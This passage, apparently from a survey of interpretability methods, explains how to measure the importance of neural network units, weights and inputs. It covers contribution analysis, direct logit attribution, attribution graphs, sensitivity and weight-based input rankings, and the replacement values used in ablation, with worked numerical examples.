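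A contribution also predicts the change in total input, not the change in output. If two hidden units each contribute 3 to a logistic output unit with no other input, the total is 6 and the output is 0.998. Removing one lowers the output to 0.953, and removing both lowers it to 0.5, so the second removal has about ten times the effect of the first even though it takes away the same amount of input. Activation times gradient, the estimate from skeletonization, would multiply each contribution by the slope at 6 and predict a fall of only 0.007 for each unit. The contribution does not shrink when the output is saturated, but finding the effect on the output still requires passing the changed total through the squashing function.

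Bullinaria used this relation to study how well networks withstand damage. Bullinaria's version takes the sign from the output unit's actual total input, not from the target, and divides each contribution by that total. If the ratio is above 1, removing the contribution reverses the total's sign, which usually changes the answer. For example, contributions of 3 and −1 give a total of 2 and an output of 0.88. Removing the 3 leaves a total of −1 and an output of 0.27.

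In the smallest networks that could learn a simple test task, every pattern depended on at least one contribution with a ratio above 1, but no pattern did in networks with more than 150 hidden units. Bullinaria found that a reasonably robust network needed tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units. In such a network, removing any one connection to an output may have almost no effect on the answers, even though the connections together produce those answers.

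Units in the middle of a deep network have no direct connection to the output, so there is no single weight to multiply by. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients, described in the previous section, to measure the contributions of such units in an image network. To avoid a three-dimensional array of inputs, hidden units and 1,000 possible classes, they measured contributions only to the highest-scoring class for each image. They then looked for groups of channels whose contributions occurred together.

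Melander and colleagues needed to remove fewer channels to stop the network recognizing a class when they chose channels from these groups than when they chose them by activation. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced the network's accuracy on black widow spiders but left its accuracy on other classes largely unaffected. Choosing by contribution also worked better than choosing by activation in a vision transformer, another type of image network, but removal was less effective there overall.

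### Direct logit attribution

Language models have a structure that makes a calculation like Sanger's useful again. Current models are mostly transformers, in which each attention head and each multilayer perceptron (MLP, a block of ordinary hidden units) adds a list of numbers to a running total called the residual stream. To score a possible next word, the model normalizes the final total, dividing it by a measure of its overall size, and takes a weighted sum of the entries. The resulting score is called a logit. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logit splits into one part for each component:

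direct contribution = Σ (number the component wrote × weight for the word) / denominator

This is called direct logit attribution. As in contribution analysis, each part is a weight times an activation, summed over the entries in the list. Researchers usually don't adjust for the target's sign, but they often subtract the logit of an incorrect word from the logit of a correct one, so that a positive contribution favors the correct word.

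The split is exact for a particular run if the denominator comes from that run. But a component's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it, because removal also changes the denominator. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and one component writes (3, 0) while another writes (0, 4). The denominator is the root mean square of the entries, 3.54. If a word's logit depends only on the first entry, with a weight of 1, the logit is 3/3.54, or 0.85, and the second component contributes nothing to it. Removing the second component still raises the logit to 1.41, because the denominator falls to 2.12.

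Papers handle normalization in different ways. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) leaves it out of its formula. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) holds the denominator fixed, and in one example the contributions it calculates add up to within 0.04 of the actual difference of 4.31 between two logits. The last layer's net contribution in that example is only 0.7. Splitting it into features (interpretable patterns of activity) shows that features related to checking and verification contribute 3.5, most of which other features offset. A large component's small net contribution can therefore hide larger, opposing contributions within it.

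Direct logit attribution credits the last component that wrote something, even if earlier components supplied the information. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how models learn to label new cases from examples in the prompt. Some attention heads collect the labels, and heads in the last six layers read what they collected and write the answer. Flipping the class changed the logit difference by −1.33. Direct logit attribution assigned −1.12 to the heads in the last six layers, although they depend on the collecting heads, which were assigned −0.36. The late MLPs contributed +0.25.

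*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) also traces an attention head's contribution back to individual words in the prompt. The head's output is a weighted sum of information from those words, so its contribution splits into one part for each word. The calculation takes the weights in that sum as given and does not explain why the head attended to those words.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the calculation from the output to the connections inside a model. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, replaced a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a small number of active features. They then drew a graph for a particular prompt, in which the strength of each link is

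link from feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight is a "virtual" weight that sums all the direct routes from s to t, including those through attention heads. As with Sanger's output units, the links into a feature add up to its total input. The feature becomes active only if that total exceeds a threshold. If a feature with a threshold of 2 has two links that each contribute 3, removing either one leaves it active, but removing both turns it off.

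The effects in Sanger's calculation were already linear, because there is no nonlinearity between a hidden unit's activation and the output unit's total input. To get linear effects in a language model, Ameisen and colleagues had to hold the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values for the prompt. Transcoder features replace the MLPs' nonlinear steps, and fixed error terms add back the difference between the features' output and the MLPs' actual output. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used transcoders to get links between features that were exactly linear for a given input.

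Holding the attention patterns fixed can leave out the most important step. If a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this omission made their graphs essentially useless. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of the attention patterns to the graphs.

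Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs by removing each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's activation was the weakest predictor of this change. Its direct link to the output, which also includes the weight, was a better predictor, consistent with Sanger's argument. The best predictor also included the feature's influence through other features, which contribution analysis leaves out.

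In another test, they compared a feature's influence on later features in the graph with the measured effect of removing it, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They cautioned that when attention is held fixed, experiments are almost certain to confirm the direct links, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. Such experiments mainly test whether the graph predicts the effects that follow from those links.

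The resemblance to Sanger's method probably does not come from direct influence, since multiplying each activation by its weight is the obvious way to divide up a weighted sum. *Summing Up the Facts* describes direct logit attribution as an extension of the logit lens, a 2020 technique for reading a model's intermediate states as predictions. It and several later papers also credit *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Ameisen and colleagues trace their approach to the same framework and to recent work on transcoders, and do not name Sanger in their discussion of related work. Melander and colleagues cite neither Sanger nor Shultz, and take the idea of a unit's contribution from neuroscience.

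## Input sensitivity: which inputs a trained network relies on

The people who build a network usually know what each input represents, such as a temperature or the brightness of a pixel. Finding out which inputs a trained network relies on therefore helps explain its answers more directly than scores for its hidden units do. It can also spare people from collecting measurements that the network doesn't need. Around 1990, several groups began to estimate an input's importance from the slope of the network's output with respect to that input.

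Unlike the slope of the error in Mozer and Smolensky's relevance score, the slope of the output can be computed without the correct answers and doesn't vanish when the network gets everything right. For example, if a network has learned to double its input perfectly, the slope of its error is 0 but the slope of its output is 2.

### The slope through one hidden layer

Suppose input i rises by a small amount ε. The total input of hidden unit j rises by ε times v_ji, the weight between them. The unit's activation rises by that amount times y_j′, the slope of its squashing function at its present total input. The change then passes through the weight w_kj to output unit k, whose own squashing function has the slope o_k′. Adding up over the hidden units and dividing by ε gives

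slope of output k with respect to input i = o_k′ × Σ w_kj × y_j′ × v_ji

Each term in the sum corresponds to one path from the input to the output. Back-propagation computes the same quantity if the backward pass starts with a slope of 1 at the chosen output unit instead of the slope of the error.

A network with two inputs, a and b, two logistic hidden units and no squashing function on its output can serve as an example:

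output = 2 × f(3a + b) − 2 × f(3a − b)

When both inputs are 1, the hidden units have total inputs of 4 and 2, and their slopes are 0.018 and 0.105. The two paths from a contribute 0.11 and −0.63, so the slope for a is −0.52. The paths from b contribute 0.04 and 0.21, so the slope for b is 0.25. When both inputs are 0, each hidden unit has a slope of 0.25. The paths from a then cancel, so the slope for a is 0. The slope for b is 1, so b looks like the only input that matters, even though the weights have not changed.

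### Summarizing the slopes over many patterns

Ranking the inputs requires one number for each, but a plain average of the slopes is unsuitable because positive and negative values can cancel. Ruck, Rogers and Kabrisky used absolute slopes in 1990. A 1994 conference paper by Zurada, Malinowski and Cloete, included in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, gives three ways to summarize the slopes. The table shows all three for the example network, calculated over the four patterns in which each input is 0 or 1.

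| Summary | Input a | Input b |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute slope | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Root mean square slope | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Largest absolute slope | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Input a has a nonzero slope on only one of the four patterns. It looks about a quarter as important as b by the mean absolute slope and half as important by the largest absolute slope. Zurada and colleagues preferred the root mean square because it matches the squared error that training minimizes. They noted that using the maximum avoids overlooking an input that matters on only a few patterns, but that a few noisy patterns can also inflate the maximum.

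### Discarding inputs

Zurada's project used networks to model transistor manufacture, and used sensitivity analysis to find irrelevant inputs to delete. If a network had several outputs, the researchers scored each input by the sensitivity of the output that responded to it most. They then sorted the inputs from highest to lowest score and looked for the largest proportional drop from one to the next. They deleted the inputs below that drop only if it was clearly larger than any other. For example, if five inputs scored 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.09 and 0.08, the largest drop would be the fivefold one after the third input, so they would delete the last two.

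The first experiment used a network with four inputs, six hidden units and two outputs, trained on 81 patterns. One output depended on inputs 1 and 2 and the other on inputs 2 and 3, so input 4 was useless. After training, the first output had low sensitivity to inputs 3 and 4, and the second had low sensitivity to inputs 1 and 4. Input 4 was the only one to which both had low sensitivity. A new network without input 4 reached the same error of 0.001 in fewer training cycles. With a useful input deleted instead, the error stayed at about 0.25.

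This is a clear success on an easy problem, since the useless input was unrelated to either output. The researchers also trained a new network after each deletion, so they did not measure the effect of removal on an already trained network.

A second experiment used 20 inputs, four outputs and 500 noisy patterns. Seven of the inputs were related to the outputs, but the researchers made the influence of two of them very small. All three summaries ranked the inputs in the same order and placed these two below some unrelated inputs. The researchers thought this acceptable because the two weak inputs made little difference at the accuracy the network was being trained to reach.

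The slopes may accurately show what the network relies on, despite the misranking. The network's error was 0.15 on its training patterns and 0.20 on new ones, which suggests that it had fitted some of the noise. A network that has fitted noise responds to irrelevant inputs, and an accurate measure of what it relies on should reflect this.

### Importance from the weights alone

Other researchers ranked inputs without running any data through the network. In 1991 Garson proposed dividing each hidden unit's outgoing weight among the inputs, in proportion to the sizes of their weights into that unit. Adding up an input's portions over all the hidden units gives its share of the total. In the example network, a has a weight of 3 into each hidden unit and b has a weight of 1 or −1, so a gets 75% and b gets 25%.

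Olden and Jackson kept the signs. Their method, usually known as connection weights, multiplies the two weights along each path and adds up the products:

importance of input i = Σ v_ji × w_j

For a, this is 3 × 2 + 3 × (−2) = 0. For b, it is 1 × 2 + (−1) × (−2) = 4. Garson's method takes absolute values, so its result doesn't show that the two paths from a push the output in opposite directions. If the hidden units had no squashing functions, the output would be 4b and a would have no effect, but Garson's method would still give a a 75% share.

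*Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (2021), which studies predictions of radon levels in an underground laboratory, uses a version of Garson's formula that has a further problem. This version divides each product of an incoming and an outgoing weight by the sum of the products for the same hidden unit. Every product in that sum contains the same outgoing weight, so that weight cancels. An input that dominates a hidden unit then gets full credit even if the unit has almost no influence on the output.

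Connection weights also give a wrong result in the example, because the hidden units have squashing functions. The method assigns an importance of 0 to a, but raising a from 0 to 1 with b at 1 lowers the output from 0.92 to 0.20. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which presents software for several of these methods, points out that connection weights ignore biases and activation functions. The method is in effect the slope formula with every y_j′ and o_k′ set to 1. Its ranking should match the slopes' ranking when all the hidden units stay in the nearly straight middle part of their curves, but not when some of them saturate.

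The omission matters more in deeper networks. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) notes that the weight-based measures were developed for networks with a single hidden layer. It argues that they are unlikely to work well with more hidden layers, because a unit's outgoing weights don't indicate its importance when the unit is inactive.

A more basic objection is that completely different sets of weights can produce the same model. Wendy Czika, who worked for the statistical software company SAS, raised this in a SAS support forum when advising a user, rboire, against measuring each input's importance by adding up its absolute weights into the first hidden layer. Czika referred the user to an essay on importance measures by Warren Sarle, also of SAS. In his neural network FAQ, Sarle refers readers to the same essay, along with a bibliography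 and the warning "don't believe everything you read in those papers".

Czika's point also applies to Garson's shares and to connection weights, as a small network of rectified units shows. Let r(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and take

output = r(a) − r(−a) + r(b + 10) − 10

As long as b is above −10, the output is a + b. But a has two paths to the output and b has one, each with a weight product of 1, so the connection weights method scores a twice as high as b, and Garson's method assigns two thirds of the total importance to a. If the network instead had two hidden units for b and one for a, it would compute the same sums, but both methods would rank b above a. The output's slope with respect to each input is 1 in both versions.

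Brett Wujek, another SAS employee, replied in the forum that the only real way to trace an input's influence was to apply the chain rule from the output back through every layer, as the slope formula does. Wujek recommended the simpler method of training a decision tree to reproduce the network's outputs and measuring the importance of the inputs in the tree. The result depends on how closely the tree copies the network, and on which inputs the tree happens to use when several would work.

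### From a slope to a removal effect

Saturation can make a slope as misleading for an input as for a weight. Suppose a network's output is f(10x − 5), where f is the logistic function. At x = 1, the output is 0.993 and the slope is about 0.07, but setting x to 0 lowers the output by about 0.99, to 0.007.

Averaging over patterns does not help if x is always 0 or 1. The slope is 0.07 at both values, so the mean absolute slope, the root mean square and the maximum are all 0.07, even though x completely determines the output. If a second input u adds 0.1u to the output, its slope is 0.1, so all three summaries rank it above x, even though removing u when it is 1 changes the output by only 0.1.

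Classifiers are especially prone to this problem, because training pushes their outputs towards 0 or 1. Zurada and colleagues developed their method for continuous outputs and wrote that extending it to classifiers would be desirable.

A common partial remedy is to multiply the slope by the input, as skeletonization multiplies a slope by an activation. This gives a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. For f(10x − 5) at x = 1, the product is the same 0.07. At x = 0.5, where the slope is 2.5, the product is 1.25, but the actual change is 0.49, and the logistic function's output can never change by more than 1. Integrated gradients avoids both the underestimate at x = 1 and the overestimate at x = 0.5.

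Multiplying by the input works better in the network with inputs a and b. Except for the two methods that use only weights, the table gives averages over the same four patterns, ignoring signs.

| Measure | Input a | Input b | Ratio of a to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garson's share | 75% | 25% | 3.0 |
| Connection weights | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Absolute slope | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Absolute slope × input | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
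| Actual change when the input is set to 0 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

The product comes closer than the slope mainly because it is 0 on patterns where the input is already 0. Removing b changes nothing on those patterns, but they account for more than half of b's total slope.

### Units and scaling

A slope also depends on the units of the input. If an output rises by 2 for each meter of length, it rises by 0.02 for each centimeter. The weights shrink by the same factor, so Garson's shares and connection weights also change with the units. To correct for this, Zurada and colleagues multiplied each slope by the range of the input and divided it by the range of the output, unless they had scaled the data before training.

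The range depends on the two most extreme values. If 499 measurements lie between 0 and 1 and someone records the 500th as 10 by mistake, the input's adjusted sensitivity rises tenfold. Sarle recommends measures of scale that resist such outliers, as part of general advice on preparing data.

The product of slope and input does not depend on the size of the unit of measurement, but it does depend on where the scale has its zero. A temperature of 20 degrees Celsius is 293 kelvins, and the slope per degree is the same on both scales, so the product is about fifteen times larger in kelvins. The Celsius product estimates the effect of cooling to the freezing point of water, while the kelvin product estimates the effect of cooling to absolute zero. If the average temperature were subtracted first, the product would estimate the effect of changing the temperature to its average.

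Scaling the data before training can change the trained network. Sarle explains that gradient descent is very sensitive to input scale, and poorly scaled inputs leave many hidden units nearly saturated at the start, which slows learning. Zurada and colleagues compared scaling the inputs from 0 to 1 with scaling them from −1 to 1. The wider range seemed to speed up training and left the relations among the sensitivities unchanged.

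### Comparisons in ecology

Ecologists took up these methods because they wanted to know which features of an environment mattered, as well as to predict what would live there. *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, 2003) compared seven methods on a real ecological data set. One used partial derivatives, the slopes described above, and another used Garson's calculation. Others disturbed each input slightly, varied one input through its range while holding the rest fixed, or added or removed inputs step by step.

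The following year, Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, objected that nobody knew the true importance of the variables in a real data set. A comparison on real data can therefore show that methods disagree, or that one is more stable than another, but not which is right. They instead generated artificial data with known relationships, trained networks on it, and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking.

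The connection weights method had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's, the one ecologists used most, did worst. The connection weights method was also the only one that consistently ranked every input correctly. The others identified only the first few important inputs or none at all.

The result is strong evidence against Garson's method, and it fits the examples above. It is weaker evidence that connection weights measure what a network relies on, because the comparison used each variable's importance in the data as its standard, and a network may have learned to rely on something else. Measuring removal effects in the trained networks would have shown whether an error came from the method or the network.

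Comparing rankings also ignores the sizes of the scores. In Mozer and Smolensky's cue salience problem, the weights put the four inputs in the same order as the measured removal effects, so they would match perfectly in a ranking comparison even though they greatly exaggerate the importance of input C.

A later test on simulated data supports measuring the effect of removal directly. *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* (2007) replaced the values of one input at a time with random ones and measured how much the network's predictions worsened. This ranked the inputs correctly on every data set, including ones with nonlinear relationships and correlated inputs, and did at least as well as connection weights. Randomizing an input is a form of removal, so the method doesn't need to estimate the effect from slopes or weights. The extra passes through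 the data take little time for an ecological model with ten inputs, but not for a network whose input is a 50,000-pixel image.

### Inputs that carry the same information

Correlated inputs complicate both direct measurement and the estimates. In *Optimal Input Selection of Neural Networks by Sensitivity Analysis*, an early application to image recognition, Takenaga, Abe and colleagues (1990) call an input redundant if it does not help with recognition or if other inputs already express it. An input of the second kind can have a large slope, because the network may be using it even though it could have used the others.

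Suppose inputs x₁ and x₂ are two readings of the same quantity and are always equal. Three networks that compute x₁, ½x₁ + ½x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ give identical outputs on all the data, but their slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0, ½ and ½, and 5 and −4, respectively. Because all three fit the data equally well, which one training produces depends only on the starting weights and any penalty on large weights.

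Discarding inputs by their slopes can be misleading when several inputs are copies of the same measurement. If ten copies each have a slope of 0.1 and an unrelated input has a slope of 0.5, a cutoff placed at the largest gap between slopes removes all ten copies, even though their combined slope of 1 is twice that of the input that stays. Deleting one input at a time and retraining after each deletion avoids this, because the network can shift its reliance to the remaining copies.

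Randomizing x₁ while leaving x₂ alone has a different drawback, because it tests the network on combinations that never occur. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) discusses the alternative of drawing new values of an input only from those that are plausible given the other inputs. This is closely related to training a new model without the input and measuring how much accuracy drops.

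For the network that computes 5x₁ − 4x₂, shuffling x₁ alone greatly increases the network's error. Drawing x₁ from the values consistent with x₂ leaves the error unchanged, because x₂ determines x₁ and the draw always returns the original value. This second test shows that x₁ adds nothing to x₂, which is useful for deciding which instrument to stop buying. Anyone running the network with both instruments needs the shuffling result, because it shows that the answers will be badly wrong if the instrument measuring x₁ fails.

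## What value takes the place of a removed part

In the example of the two instruments, shuffling an input and drawing plausible values for it led to opposite conclusions about the same network because the two methods put different numbers in the input's place. The same problem arises for hidden units. The units that a removed unit fed still sum their inputs, so leaving it out is the same as setting its activation to zero. Removing a unit is therefore well defined only once someone chooses a replacement value, the number that stands in for the missing activation.

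### What zero means

Skeletonization and Optimal Brain Damage both replace the removed part with zero. Zero is a natural choice for a weight because a connection with zero weight does nothing. For an activation, the meaning of zero depends on the scale. In Mozer and Smolensky's simulations, activations ranged from −1 to 1 and every input was either −1 or 1, so zero was the midpoint. If 1 stood for a long car in their trains puzzle and −1 for a short one, an input of 0 meant neither. Logistic units have activations between 0 and 1, so zero is one end of their range. With inputs on that scale, setting the car-length input to zero would mark every car as short.

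The same network can be described with a unit's activation on a 0-to-1 scale or a −1-to-1 scale. An activation of 0.9 on the first scale becomes 0.8 on the second. If the outgoing weight is 5 on the first scale, halving it to 2.5 and adding 2.5 to the receiving unit's bias keeps the total input the same, since 0.9 × 5 and 0.8 × 2.5 + 2.5 both equal 4.5. But setting the activation to zero removes 4.5 from that input on the first scale and only 2 on the second. The measured effect of zeroing a unit therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, even though that choice doesn't change what the network computes. Replacing the activation with its average gives the same result on both scales.

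### Folding the average into a bias

Suppose the constant unit from the first section, whose activation is 0.9 on every pattern, feeds three units over weights of 5, −2 and 0.5. Setting its activation to zero changes their total inputs by −4.5, 1.8 and −0.45. If the first of the three is a logistic unit whose total input normally varies between −0.5 and 0.5, its activation normally varies between 0.38 and 0.62. After the shift, it varies only between 0.007 and 0.018. Zeroing a unit that carried no information has almost switched off another that may have carried a lot. Replacing the constant unit's activation with its average, 0.9, changes nothing.

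The same is true of the hidden unit in the earlier example with three training cases. Its activation is always 1, so replacing it with its average does not change the error, whereas zeroing it raised the error by 1.33.

Mozer and Smolensky only mentioned the idea of replacing a constant unit with a bias, but Sietsma and Dow made it part of a trimming procedure in 1988. As Reed and Marks describe it, the designer searches a trained network of threshold units for any whose output is the same on every pattern. The designer deletes such a unit and adjusts the thresholds of the units it fed to make up for the missing constant. If two units always respond alike, the designer can delete one and add its outgoing weights to the other's, so that the remaining unit supplies the correct replacement value on every pattern.

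The replacement value also depends on which side of a unit is cut. Kruschke's method, which Reed and Marks also cover, shrinks a unit's incoming weights together towards zero. Once they reach zero, the unit outputs a constant, which is 0.5 for a logistic unit with no bias. Cutting the outgoing weights instead replaces the unit's output with zero.

Moody and Utans, who used networks to predict corporate bond ratings, measured how much the error rose when they replaced an input with its average. They removed inputs in order of this measure and used an estimate of the error on new cases to decide how many to remove.

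Single connections can be treated the same way. Thimm and Fiesler, in *Pruning of Neural Networks*, credit Sietsma and Dow with a rule that removes the connections whose contributions (weight times activation) have the smallest variance, and adds each one's average contribution to the receiving unit's bias. The variance is the right quantity here because removal changes the receiving unit's total input on each pattern by the average contribution minus the actual one, and the mean square of that change is the variance. Without the adjustment to the bias, the mean square is the variance plus the square of the average. For the constant unit's weight of 5, the mean square is 0 with the adjustment and 20.25 without it. The score that Sun and colleagues use to prune language models corresponds to the mean square without the adjustment, because it is calculated as if nothing replaces the lost average.

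Thimm and Fiesler compared five rules on networks that also take products of inputs, retraining after deletions where necessary. They were surprised that removing the smallest weights and removing the connections with the smallest variance both trimmed networks better than Karnin's estimate or skeletonization. They describe adding a removed connection's average contribution to the bias only for these two rules. This adjustment may explain some of the advantage, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the choice of connections.

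### The first-order estimate for any replacement value

A gate can mix an activation a with a replacement value r, sending out αa + (1 − α)r. At 1 it passes the activation unchanged, and at 0 it passes only the replacement. The steps that gave the skeletonization score then give a more general estimate:

estimated rise in error = Σ (r − a) × (slope of E with respect to a)

The estimated effect of replacing a unit's activation with a value r is the sum of (r − activation) times gradient. If r is zero, this is minus the sum of activation times gradient, which is the skeletonization score. If r is the unit's average activation, a unit whose activation is constant gets an estimate of exactly zero, whatever its gradients. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* applies the same formula to language models, taking r from a run on another prompt.

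Replacing a unit's activation with zero or with its average can give very different estimates. Suppose a unit has activations of 0.8 and 0.9 on two patterns, with slopes of −0.5 and −0.3. Its skeletonization score, which estimates the effect of setting it to zero, is 0.40 + 0.27 = 0.67. Its average activation is 0.85, so the estimate for replacing it with the average is 0.05 × (−0.5) + (−0.05) × (−0.3) = −0.01. The skeletonization score comes almost entirely from the unit's average activation, not from how its activation varies between patterns.

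At a minimum of the training error, the estimate is zero for every constant replacement value r if the receiving units have biases. The activation times the gradient with respect to it sums to zero over the training data. The gradient alone also sums to zero, because adding a small constant to the activation has the same effect as slightly changing those biases. The estimate can be nonzero if the replacement value varies with the input, or if the error measure is not the one that training minimized.

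The formula also gives the same estimate on average whether r is the unit's mean or its activation on a randomly chosen other input, because r − a averages to the mean minus a in both cases. Any difference between the actual average effects of the two replacements comes from curvature, which a first-order estimate ignores.

### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a part's value can worsen a model's performance. The replacement deletes information that later parts of the model were using, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The false information may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may contradict information from other parts and put the model into a state that never occurred in training. They argue that a measure of importance should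 capture the effect of deletion and as little of the effect of spoofing as possible.

Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, replaces an activation with the constant that minimizes the loss on the chosen data. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better on average, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses from different constants, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Li and Janson conclude that any extra loss from using zero, the mean or a random draw instead must be spoofing, because all these replacements remove the same information.

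Suppose an activation a is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and another activation b always equals a. The table compares replacements for a by the mean squared change each causes in the output, for three calculations that later layers might perform.

| Output | Zero | Mean (2) | Value from a random input | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (a − 2)² | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (a − b)² | 41 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

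Only the first output depends on the value of a. The second is always 1 and the third is always 0, so all the damage in those rows comes from the replacement. The mean causes damage in the second row because a is never 2. A value from a random input causes none there, but it causes a lot in the third row, where it can be inconsistent with b. Even the best constant causes some damage in the third row, which illustrates Li and Janson's caution that their method does not eliminate spoofing.

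### What each replacement measures

Replacing a part's output with zero tests what happens when the part sends nothing. This suits a transformer in one respect, since a head set to zero adds nothing to the residual stream. But the later layers were trained on a total that included the head's usual output, and removing that output can be as disruptive as losing the constant unit above. Training with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, makes zero a less unusual input. Li and Janson warn that dropout also encourages a network to spread its work over redundant parts, which makes the network harder to interpret.

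Replacing a part's output with its mean keeps the usual output and tests how much the model depends on variation around it. The result depends on which data the mean is computed over. Nanda notes that on prompts where the next word should always be a name, a model probably has some machinery for working out that a name comes next. If one head sends that signal equally strongly on every prompt, replacing its output with the mean over those prompts leaves the signal in place, so the head looks unimportant. A mean over general text would remove most of the signal. The mean can also be a blend that no real input produces, as in the second row of the table.

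Replacing a part's value with its value on another input, often called resampling, measures how much the part's information about the current input matters. The new value is within the part's normal range, but it can be impossible in combination with the rest of the network's values. For example, if a head carries the name Mary and its replacement carries Sarah, later layers may receive both names. With correlated inputs, one can avoid this by drawing only values that fit the others, but that rarely works inside a model. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, which leaves little to vary.

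Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do on the data without any information from the part. The constant doesn't have to be a value the part normally produces, so it can still put the model in an unfamiliar state if that state happens to give good answers. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constant may bring out mechanisms the model was not using for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

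Optimal ablation resembles the adjustment in Optimal Brain Surgeon but is more limited. For a unit that feeds ordinary weighted sums, replacing its output with the best constant is equivalent to deleting the unit and shifting the receiving units' biases in proportion to its outgoing weights. Optimal Brain Surgeon instead adjusts all the remaining weights. Both methods measure the damage that remains after some compensation, so both give a low score to a unit that a bias could replace. Someone who counts a steady signal as part of a unit's contribution would replace the output with zero instead, or with a mean taken from broader data.

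The measured effect also depends on the choice of loss. Li and Janson measure how far the model's predictions move from its original ones, so their removal effect is never negative. A part that only adds noise to the predictions can therefore look important, even if removing it would not make the answers less accurate. Mozer and Smolensky's relevance, by contrast, is negative for a harmful unit.

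### How much the choices disagree

Li and Janson compared the replacements on GPT-2 small by removing each attention head and MLP in turn. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". Another replacement was the activation from a matched prompt with different names. They consider this the best of the earlier methods when a matched prompt is available, because it shares most of its words with the original and so causes few contradictions. The table gives their results for the median component, with the effect under optimal ablation set to 1.

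| Replacement value | Size of removal effect | Rank correlation with matched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt | 5.6 | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0.907 |
| Value from a matched prompt | 1.1 | 1 |

Zeroing a typical component did nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant. The ranking of components also changed, so a researcher who used zeros and one who used values from matched prompts could pick out quite different heads as important. Using the value from a random prompt had a little under twice the effect of using the mean, close to the factor of two in the first row of the earlier table.

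The correlations show which methods agree with matched prompts, so they are evidence of accuracy only if matched prompts are a good standard. They also come from one task and one small model. Nanda believes GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which might have made zeroing a head less disruptive, but dropout typically zeroes scattered individual values and rarely a whole head.

The disagreement also affects judgments about circuits, which are small sets of connections that are supposed to be enough to perform a task. To test a circuit, researchers keep its connections and replace the values passing along all the others. On the names task, with 1,000 connections kept, the best circuits found with optimal ablation had 32% less loss than those found with matched prompts, 62% less than those found with means, and 88% less than those found with random prompts.

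Earlier researchers had worked out circuits by hand for this task and for completing a range of years. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had 29% less loss than the handmade ones on the first task and 42% less on the second. Under the other replacements, automatic searches found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less loss on the first task and 70% to 84% less on the second. The handmade circuits look fairly good under optimal ablation but poor under the other replacements.

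Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, since the handmade circuits rest on a detailed understanding of the model. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because their search trains the constants together with the circuit, and a large set of trained constants can make up for some of what the removed connections did. A low loss therefore shows that the remaining connections can do the task with help from the constants, but not that the original model did it that way.

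Noise is another common replacement, but it removes only part of the information. Li and Janson tested it on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where the correct answer had an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise to the words that named the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", lowered this to 12.3%, while replacing them with a trained constant lowered it to 8.7%. They then restored the original outputs of five neighboring attention layers at a time, at the last word of the prompt. After noise, the best group recovered 20.2% of the lost probability, and a range of middle layers recovered 7.0% on average. After the constant, the best group recovered 42.6% and the middle layers 1.7%, which distinguished the layers that mattered from the others much more clearly.

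Finding the best constants takes extra computation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task, starts each constant at the mean and improves it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps of 20 prompts. A run ends early if the loss on separate data has not improved for 150 steps. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, so a full run for each would take about 3.1 million forward and backward passes on single prompts. Zeroing each component and measuring the effect on 1,000 prompts would take 157,000 forward passes, including 1,000 with the model intact.

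*MIB* computes the constant for each component separately and then uses these constants to search for circuits. Li and Janson had avoided this because the best constant for one component depends on which others are missing. In the third row of the earlier table, for example, the best replacement for a is 2 while b is present, but 3 once b has been set to 3.

### Influence and parallels

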